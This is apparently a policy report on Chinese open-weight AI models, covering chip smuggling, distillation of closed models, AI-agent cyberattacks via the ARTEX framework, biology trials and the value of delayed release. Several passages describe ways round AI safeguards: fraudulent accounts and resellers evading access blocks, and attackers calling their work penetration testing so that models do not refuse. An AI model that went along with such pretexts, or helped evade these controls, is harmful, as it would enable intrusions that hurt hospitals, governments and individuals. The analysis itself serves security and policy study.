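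More detailed evidence emerged in November, though it concerns different chips. Bloomberg obtained financing documents for a deal, signed in August, under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the rental was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated at 350% above the American rate. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and used them and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

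Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and did not take part in or approve the financing. A borrower could have invented a famous customer to get a loan. But Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about them, which is hard to explain if they were an ordinary error. Bloomberg could not establish how the servers reached China or whether anyone had a license for them. Nvidia and the server maker, Super Micro, say they do not do business with the firms involved.

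Moonshot cannot have trained Kimi K3 on these servers, because it launched K3 before the date of the deal. There would also be too few of them to train such a model from scratch. The 32 servers hold 256 chips, at eight chips each. Training a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. If each chip sustained 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the training would take more than a year. The servers would be more useful for fine-tuning, experiments or serving customers.

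Moonshot is the Chinese developer most likely to have failed the legal compliance test, but the public evidence does not prove that it did. Any breach would be in how the company got its chips, not in publishing K3's weights.

### Keeping Chinese developers away from closed models

American companies control access to their models mainly through contracts. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from China since July 2024. Anthropic does not sell Claude there either, and in September 2025 it excluded companies elsewhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Both forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. Someone who breaks these terms can lose their account or be sued, but has not necessarily committed a crime.

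These blocks are easy to avoid because services identify customers by account, payment method and internet address, and a customer can use someone else's. Resellers buy access in a permitted country, pass on requests from China, and open another account if the company closes one.

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed a much stricter block, barring foreign access to the models even for Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The block worked for those 18 days,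 but only because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard and usually legitimate technique, and companies often use it to make small versions of their own models. With someone else's closed model as the teacher, it has four steps:

1. **Queries.** The developer writes a large set of prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
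2. **Collection.** It sends them to the teacher through the API and saves the answers, often with several attempts at each problem.
3. **Filtering.** It runs the code, checks the mathematics, and throws out wrong answers, duplicates and refusals.
4. **Training.** It adjusts the student's weights to make the remaining answers more likely.

In the last step, the developer minimizes a loss that adds up, over every token y_t of the teacher's answer to a prompt x,

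L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the student gives to that token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 50%, it adds only 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student learns to produce similar solutions to problems it has not seen.

A closed teacher model's API usually returns only the chosen words, whereas someone who has the weights can read the probability of every possible next token and learn more from each answer. American companies also hide or summarize most of their models' private reasoning. A developer can work around this by asking the teacher to explain its steps, or by having it grade the student's answers and using the grades as rewards in further training.

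Distillation is good at teaching a student model how to work through problems it can nearly solve. The best-known example is in DeepSeek's report on R1. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, and it solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, it solved 47%.

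Distillation is much worse at transferring broad knowledge or skills that the collected answers do not cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had copied its style and closed little of the gap on tasks missing from the training data. These small models were far weaker than Kimi K3, which could learn more from the same answers.

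Safeguards transfer poorly too. The teacher's filters run on its servers and are not part of the answers the student trains on. If the developer throws out refusals in the third step, it removes examples that could have taught the student to refuse.

### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

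| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities Anthropic said it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

The average account would have made about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to detect individually. The cost would also have been modest. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens.

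The companies' possible gains were limited, since the estimated 32 billion tokens are about a thousandth of the 30 trillion that might be used in the first stage of training a large model. Claude's answers could have improved how these models used tools or wrote code, but the companies still had to build capable models first. DeepSeek's alleged share was about 1% of the total, far too little to explain its success, although even a small number of well-chosen answers or grades can be useful.

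Anthropic is well placed to know what happened on its own service. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and information from other companies. But it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the evidence links the accounts to the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them and has long argued for stricter chip controls, and its announcement supported that argument. The three companies did not immediately reply in public.

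### The White House allegation about Kimi K3

In the July post where he discussed chips, Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. He described a "sophisticated internal platform" for "large scale distillation against US models" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He wrote that legitimate distillation was fair but covert theft of American technology was not. Press accounts of the post mention no supporting records, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

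Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5 in training K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, switched it off after the order of June 12, and could offer it again only after June 30. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16. Unless it had some other access, Moonshot had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. That is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, since labs can switch to a new model quickly. Anthropic said in February that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. But Moonshot could not have built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in three weeks, so most of K3's ability must have come from earlier work, which may or may not have included distilling older Claude models.

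The Decoder links K3's weakness in hacking to distillation, but this weakness supports the allegation only indirectly. A model trained on Claude's filtered answers would be weak at hacking, but so would one whose developer had concentrated on other skills. Moonshot's K2 Thinking already had the same weakness in November 2025, seven months before Fable came out.

Beijing rejects the accusations. In October its commerce ministry attributed the progress of Chinese AI companies to "long-term commitment to basic research" and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). This general denial does not address the accounts that Anthropic described or the platform that Kratsios described.

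### What Beijing protested in October 2026

The ministry's October 20 statement objected to two American measures that had become public the day before: a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies and financial sanctions over trade secrets taken from Google. Neither measure punished a company for distillation or for publishing weights.

The Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove DeepSeek software from their systems, including other companies' applications built on it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July. The Chinese ministry described it as a general ban on Chinese companies' AI products, but the reports name only DeepSeek.

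Reports differ on the reason for the order. ChinaTechNews cites the danger of sensitive data reaching China, while a BBC report summarized in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) found that the department had not specified the threats. The data argument applies to DeepSeek's app and website, but it is weaker for a downloaded model running on an agency's own servers, which the order also covers. CAISI's finding that attackers could easily hijack agents running on R1-0528 would still be a reason for caution there. The order probably had little immediate effect, since no agency is publicly known to have been using DeepSeek.

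The sanctions named five entities: Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a startup; MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that gave it seed money; and three partnerships connected to MiraclePlus. Zhisuan's founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google engineer. Prosecutors presented evidence that he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network, and a jury convicted him in January. A judge then dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to one year in prison on the rest, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

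The State Department acted under a law that requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. They have until January 19, 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

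None of the leading open-weight developers was on the list, so the sanctions do not affect Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek models. They could make American investors more careful about funding Chinese startups. The sanctions also concern a clearer wrong than distillation. Ding took internal documents that Google had never shown to outsiders, whereas a distiller collects answers that a company sells, even if the distiller lied about its identity to buy them.

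### Whether chip controls encouraged open release

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions helped make China's AI sector more open. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after launching K3 fits that argument. Besides their study of forked projects, Jin and colleagues report that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted relative to American research towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They also compare open models to OpenHarmony, an open operating system that Huawei and other firms could build on after American restrictions limited Huawei's access to parts of Android.

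Comparisons of Chinese research before and after the October 2022 chip controls are hard to interpret because OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the controls, so they also reflect the worldwide rush into language models. Chinese researchers also had less money and fewer chips than American researchers, and might have concentrated on efficiency even without the controls.

Chinese support for openness also predates the controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to an official strategy from 2015, and they note that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the United States restricted chip exports. Meta and Mistral published their weights even though no foreign government was limiting their supply of chips. China's shortage also comes partly from its own import controls. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*,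 describes Moonshot as having evaded both Chinese import controls and American export controls.

As Nvidia and then the Commerce Department restricted rentals abroad in late 2026, Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, MiniMax delayed M4, and DeepSeek wrote rules for withholding models. This is also a problem for the argument that scarcity alone produced openness, which implies that Chinese companies should have published more readily. The controls probably strengthened an existing preference for openness, especially at companies without large clouds, but they don't explain where that preference came from, and lifting them would not necessarily end it.

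### Whether a hosted model gives away its abilities

Distillation also challenges the assumption that keeping a model's weights private keeps its abilities private. When a company sells access to a model, customers can collect its outputs. With enough of them, a competitor can train some of the same ability into its own model and publish the weights. Anyone can then distill the published model without accounts or limits. If distillation worked perfectly, keeping the original weights private would protect the weights themselves but not the model's abilities.

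DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows that a determined developer can transfer considerable ability through distillation, at least in mathematics. The accounts that Anthropic described suggest that regional blocks do little to stop such a developer. But the transfer is incomplete. The student's developer still needs the chips and skill to build a strong model, and it can collect only the answers that the teacher model gives. Much of the hacking ability that UK AISI and CAISI measured in American models, with the filters switched off, was never available to customers, and a distiller would have had to get past the filters repeatedly to collect it.

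Chinese models' recent progress in hacking is better evidence that they can catch up without distilling American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 even after Moonshot had removed hacking material from Kimi's training data. Both Chinese models may have learned general programming from Claude's answers, but they are unlikely to have learned advanced hacking that way, because Anthropic's filters blocked such answers. MiniMax says that M4's dangerous skills emerged partly from reinforcement learning, which requires tasks with checkable results and a lot of computing power but no American model.

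Developers of closed models can make distillation slower and more expensive by hiding a model's reasoning, checking customers' identities and looking for coordinated accounts. Each of these measures also inconveniences honest users, and Anthropic found in June that a blanket ban on foreigners can shut out everyone. A developer can fully prevent distillation only by keeping the model off the market, and competitors can still reach the same ability by themselves.

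## Recorded use and misuse of Chinese open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot see who uses them. Outsiders learn about the use of Chinese open-weight models from download counts, scientific papers and security investigations. Investigators often get their evidence because an attacker made a mistake.

### Downloads, derivatives and hosted use

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Qwen overtook Llama in downloads on Hugging Face in September 2025, and 63% of the site's new derivatives that month (models made by fine-tuning or otherwise altering an existing one) came from Chinese models.

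Hugging Face's download counts measure requests for a model's files, so they don't show how many people use it. A server that fetches a model each time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while a company that downloads the model once may serve it to a million customers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites Meta's 2024 announcement of nearly 350 million Llama downloads, which must include many repeat and automated ones. Download counts also don't show whether anyone ran the model or what they used it for, and they miss copies that people get elsewhere. Counts of derivative models are an unreliable measure of use too, since many derivatives are compressed copies or experiments that hardly anyone uses.

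Hosted use is harder still to measure. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 reach it through a hosting company, and there is no public total across hosts. Price is probably a large part of open-weight models' appeal. Björkegren cites two studies that found them 70-90% cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability. One of the studies found that open models' share of an online marketplace changed with their relative price and ability, so many customers seem to care more about value than openness.

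### Open-weight models in scientific papers

Scientific papers are better evidence of actual use, because authors usually name the model they worked with. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text papers for the names of language models. A name alone is weak evidence that a paper used the model, because "Solar" usually refers to energy from the sun rather than the model SOLAR, and many papers mention a model only as background.

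Dunivin therefore trained classifiers, small language models that sort text, to determine whether a name really referred to a model and whether the researchers had used that model in their work. Another classifier removed statements about using AI to write or edit the paper. The classifier for use matched its reference labels 89% of the time. Those labels came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model whose labeling Dunivin had first checked against passages labeled by hand. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

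Papers that use several model families often compare them, and so routinely include both open and closed models. Researchers who use only one family have to choose which. The table gives the percentage of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each family.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
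| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of the papers that used only one model family. Chinese models have since taken much of the share GPT lost, and by 2026 they made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in these papers. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Kimi barely appears, partly because papers take months to write and publish, and because the data end before Moonshot launched K3.

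Dunivin compared 48,129 single-family papers with available author data, adjusting for research field and publication date. Papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. For example, if 30% of papers without such an author used an open-weight model, about 49% of otherwise similar papers with such an author would.

The difference came entirely from Chinese models. In 2026, the adjusted share of papers using a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% at Chinese institutions and 9.2% among papers with no observed link to China. For other open-weight models, the Chinese institutions' share was slightly lower, at 15.0% against 18.5%. If Chinese researchers valued openness for its own sake, we would expect them to have used Llama and Mistral more than others did. Dunivin concludes that researchers weigh price, performance, language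 and local support together, and that open weights attract them only when the model is also competitive on these factors.

The geographic comparison left out most of the 2026 papers using Qwen because only 39.5% of them had a usable country for the first or last author. This omission could affect the comparison, and it helps explain why the open-weight share in the smaller sample was 35.8%, well below the 44.0% in the table. The study's data also do not show whether researchers downloaded a model or paid a company to run it.

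### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC referred to open models in general, but American investigators have named Chinese ones.

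The framework that has drawn the most attention is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published on GitHub in the summer of 2026. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents. The agents scan the target, try possible ways to break in, and use any passwords they find to get further into it. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator has to connect one.

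The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a November 13 alert, describes attacks since August on banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies, among others. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Others broke into ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

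The FBI's alert also contains the clearest public evidence about Chinese models. They were the most common models on ARTEX systems that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to their capability, their low price, and their lack of visible safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing (an authorized attack to find security flaws). CAISI had found the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

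This evidence does not show that anyone downloaded DeepSeek's weights. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to "external LLM providers", and an attacker could have paid DeepSeek for access. In that case, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account, and keeping the weights private would not have prevented the attack. Publishing the weights matters if the attacker ran the model on a private server or another company's server, which DeepSeek did not control. Without account records or the attackers' network settings, outsiders cannot tell how common each arrangement was.

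The best-documented espionage case is in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that a group with links to China had connected ARTEX AI agents to DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". One of the group's control servers intermittently exposed files to the internet, including transcripts of what the agents had done. Over 11 days in October, the server directed attacks on organizations in at least 14 countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The intruders gained deep access to two Latin American foreign ministries.

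Reports of the group's success differ widely. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organizations. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports 140 compromised targets. The two figures may cover different things, such as individual systems rather than whole organizations, or partly successful attempts. Nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions.

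On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes worldwide campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Investigators found scripts on the attackers' servers for testing login pages and trying common passwords on many accounts. They can also recognize some ARTEX attacks because the software puts its name in its web requests. The warning's technical description does not name a model. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that officials had connected ARTEX to breaches at both agencies.

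Attackers use closed models too. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompts that attackers typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which Cisco's security researchers collected. Greig reports that Amazon found ARTEX users stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI services. The thieves then used the stolen keys to run models that looked for more keys, at the victims' expense.

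| Report | How investigators knew | Chinese model named | Closed model involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasini, August | Prompt logs from attackers' machines | None | Yes, several hosted tools |
| CrowdStrike, October | Transcripts on an exposed control server | DeepSeek | Possibly, "another commercial LLM" |
| FBI, November | Analysis of ARTEX systems that attackers controlled | Mainly DeepSeek Flash | ARTEX supports Claude and GPT; extent of use unclear |
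| NCSC, November | Incidents that organizations reported | None | Probably, through illegal resellers |
| FBI, December | Incident reports and its own investigations | None | Not stated |

The models mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. According to the NCSC, none of the exploited weaknesses was new, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. DeepSeek V4 had been available since April, months before attacks rose, which suggests that ARTEX was the more immediate cause. Attackers favored the inexpensive Flash versions, so they did not need the strongest Chinese model.

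ARTEX's developer, who said it was meant for authorized testing, removed it from GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse. This was no more effective than withdrawing published weights would be, because other people had already copied and adapted ARTEX, and a commercial version remains on sale.

### Why known cases understate open-weight misuse

A company that hosts a model can read its customers' requests, link suspicious accounts and publish what it finds. Anthropic's allegations about distillation depended on such records. When someone runs a model on a private machine, the developer receives no data. The victim of an attack may see that it was automated, but can seldom tell from the network traffic which model generated the commands.

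To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that 100 attackers use a hosted closed model and another 100 run an open-weight model privately. The hosting company catches 60 of its 100. Break-in investigators then identify the model in a tenth of the remaining cases, which adds 4 closed-model cases and 10 open-weight ones. The public record would contain 64 closed-model cases and 10 open-weight ones, even though equal numbers of attackers used each model.

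ARTEX investigations avoid part of this problem because they start from the attackers' own systems, but they depend on the attackers being careless. CrowdStrike used a server that had been left exposed, and the cloud security company Wiz reconstructed another attack from an operator's leaked logs. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes that second attack from both sides. In early November, Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 machines whose ARTEX consoles were visible from the internet. The FBI soon put the number above 1,600 and thought the real total was probably much higher, because scanners cannot see systems behind firewalls. Some of the visible consoles may belong to people doing lawful tests.

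DeepSeek's share of ARTEX use may not reflect its share of AI-assisted hacking in general. A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, and several of the groups known to use it have links to China, so they may prefer Chinese models for reasons of language and access. Biasini's logs are biased in the opposite direction, because Cisco collected them from machines running mostly American tools. Some local use is hidden, so the known cases are a minimum for open-weight misuse, but nobody can yet say what share of all AI-assisted attacks involves a Chinese model.

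### Defensive use

The same skills can help an organization find flaws in its own software, and with an open-weight model it can do this without sending confidential code abroad. Few examples with Chinese models have been published, but organizations have little reason to announce which model found their weaknesses, so private defensive use probably goes uncounted too.

The best recorded example of AI-assisted defense involves frontier models in general. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month of testing across nine government organizations, with £13,000 spent on tokens. The models traced weaknesses from one service to another, which conventional scanners cannot do. One flaw let an outsider trigger an automated process in a government code repository by posting a specially written comment. The organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone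 had exploited the flaws.

That work would have cost more if the organizations had wanted to keep it private and use a model as large as Kimi K3. A server for K3 rents for roughly $1,300 a day, so £13,000 would cover only about two weeks. A smaller model on one $2-an-hour chip would cost about $1,400 for the whole month, but it would probably miss more flaws.

Software makers are already repairing flaws at an unusual rate. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that attackers still have an advantage because they can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly shuts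 down a hospital system causes harm. The FBI nevertheless recommends containing stolen passwords and infected machines automatically and having staff review the action afterwards. It also recommends continuous automated testing, which ARTEX or a similar tool could do lawfully.

### Human trials in biology

No one is publicly known to have made a biological weapon with help from a Chinese open-weight model, though private use would be as hard to detect as it is in hacking. Trials offer more direct evidence of what AI help can do by comparing volunteers who are given a language model with volunteers who have only the internet.

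The trial results depend on both the model and the task. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, 100 biologists and students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by participants who had only the internet.

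*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI help and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not significant. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The results still suggest that in mid-2025 a good written answer was not enough to make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill.

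No one appears to have published a comparable trial of the Chinese models of late 2026. If the lag in biology is also under a year, the newest open-weight models are already better than the models Hong and colleagues tested. Their result is therefore more informative about Chinese models from early 2026 than about Kimi K3.1 Pro. A trial of a current open-weight model would also need a copy with its refusals trained away.

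## How much delay a closed release still gains

The best closed models are more capable than the inexpensive ones attackers are known to have used in late 2026, but open-weight models have tended to match the best closed ones at hacking within four to seven months. Keeping such a model closed therefore delays misuse but does not permanently prevent it. The value of the delay depends on who has to wait and on what defenders do in the meantime.

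### Who has to wait

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* starts from the fact that withholding a model delays some people more than others. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, can look for the same ability elsewhere by stealing a model's weights, buying access through an intermediary, distilling a hosted model or downloading a foreign one. Defenders such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers may find substitutes too, but often more slowly. Casual attackers have almost no alternative until a capable model is easy to get.

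Commey assigns each group a rate, λ (lambda), at which it finds an adequate substitute, measured per year. The rate is λS for sophisticated attackers and λD for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means six months. After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. A criminal group that could steal a model at a rate of 0.25 a year and get one through a reseller at 0.70 would have a total rate of 0.95.

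If a company publishes its model at once, every group has it. If the company withholds it, a group has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The capability that release adds is the difference between the two, multiplied by q, the model's usefulness to that group:

ΔC = q · e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These rates are illustrative and were not estimated from data. After one year, release would have added 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability and 0.50q to the defenders'. Defenders gain more because, without the release, they would have been more likely to still be waiting.

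This result alone does not favor release, because it measures capability, not what people do with it. If the model were more than about 1.28 times as useful to attackers as to defenders, release would help attackers more, even though they find substitutes faster. Defenders could also be the faster group, since a large software company may find a substitute sooner than a criminal group. In one of Commey's examples, defenders search much faster than attackers, and release helps attackers 3.7 times as much as it helps defenders.

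Casual attackers matter even more. They have no other route to the capability, so their λ is zero and release gives them all of q. If a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, release has a net benefit of 0.11q before counting casual attackers. That benefit disappears if casual attackers do 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated ones. Commey also includes a separate penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

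### Adding a foreign open-weight release

Suppose Chinese developers take six months on average to publish a model as good as the withheld one, which is a rate of 2 a year. Commey's rates already include foreign releases, so adding 2 to them assumes that these releases have become much faster than the baseline implies.

| Group | Total rate, before and after adding 2 | Added by release after one year, original rates | Added by release after one year, with the extra route |
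|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95; 2.95 | 0.39q | 0.05q |
| Defenders | 0.70; 2.70 | 0.50q | 0.07q |
| Casual attackers | 0; 2 | q | 0.14q |

For casual attackers, the uplift that withholding still prevents after a year falls from all of q to 0.14q.

The foreign route multiplies every figure by e^(−2), or about 0.14. It therefore doesn't change which group gains most from release, or how little harm by casual attackers would cancel the benefit, but it makes the decision less important. After a year, withholding prevents only about a seventh of the misuse, and denies defenders only about a seventh of the help, that it would without the foreign route. People who say that a coming Chinese release makes an American one harmless should accept that it also makes the American one much less useful to defenders.

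A constant rate describes these releases poorly. It implies that a foreign release could come in the first week or not for three years, whereas open-weight developers have been fairly regular. If the lag were always exactly six months, withholding would work fully against casual attackers until the foreign release and then stop working.

| Months since the closed launch | Uplift still prevented, constant rate of 2 | Uplift still prevented, fixed six-month lag |
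|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61q | q |
| 5 | 0.43q | q |
| 7 | 0.31q | 0 |
| 12 | 0.14q | 0 |

The average delay is six months in both columns. With a fixed lag, the company knows roughly when its protection will end and can plan for it, but it can't count on the 0.14q that would remain after a year under the constant rate.

In 2026, a closed release thus delayed hackers with no other way to get the capability by roughly four to seven months, plus the time they needed to set up the open-weight model. Sophisticated attackers wait less, a little under five months on average, assuming Commey's rate of 0.95 and a fixed six-month foreign lag. The gain for biology is much less certain because evaluators have measured the lag in that field less thoroughly.

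A public release also reaches everyone at once, whereas Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption does not affect the figures for a single group, but it overstates the chance that attackers have the ability while defenders lack it. At the original rates, that chance is 30% after one year. Adding the foreign route separately for each side reduces it to 6.4%, and treating the foreign release as one shared event reduces it to 4.1%. Unlike theft, publication cannot give attackers exclusive access, but a criminal group that can rent a large server may still start using a model like Kimi K3 well before a small hospital does.

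### Giving selected defenders a head start

A company can make better use of the delay by giving selected defenders the model early. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender finishes deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The defender deploys protection at rate μ (mu), and the window lasts τ (tau) years. The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either of them finishes before the window closes.

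If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and the window lasts six months (τ = 0.5), the chance of a head start is 0.74 with λS at 0.95. Adding the foreign route raises λS to 2.95 and lowers the chance to 0.56. These defenders are fast, since 4 is the top of the range in Commey's main set of simulations. At the baseline μ of 2.5, adding the foreign route lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.43.

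A longer defender-first window barely helps once the foreign route is open. Even if the window never closed, the chance would rise only from 0.56 to 0.58. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to 0.73, almost what it was without the foreign route. A company with money for a defender-first window should therefore spend it on fixing flaws faster.

Regular foreign releases are easier to plan around than unpredictable ones. If the Chinese model always arrived after exactly six months, the window would end on the day the company had planned, and the chance of a head start would stay at 0.74. If it always arrived after four months, the chance would be 0.65.

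Commey also compared four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions. In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best, narrowly ahead of releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. A company could not expect to keep exclusive access for that long if open-weight developers caught up in half a year. He recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches, because reaching a set date is not evidence that anyone is safer.

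The formula leaves out leaks of the model by selected defenders, fixes that don't work, and most differences between defenders. Those differences were large in the best-documented defender-first release so far.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a program for sharing it with defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output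 tokens.

Anthropic set no end date. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of such models. It then widened access in stages:

- **June 2.** About 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries, became eligible once they met security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
- **June 9.** The public got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Its filters pass requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, while approved defenders can use Mythos 5 without the hacking filters (Anthropic lifted the biology filters separately, for selected researchers).
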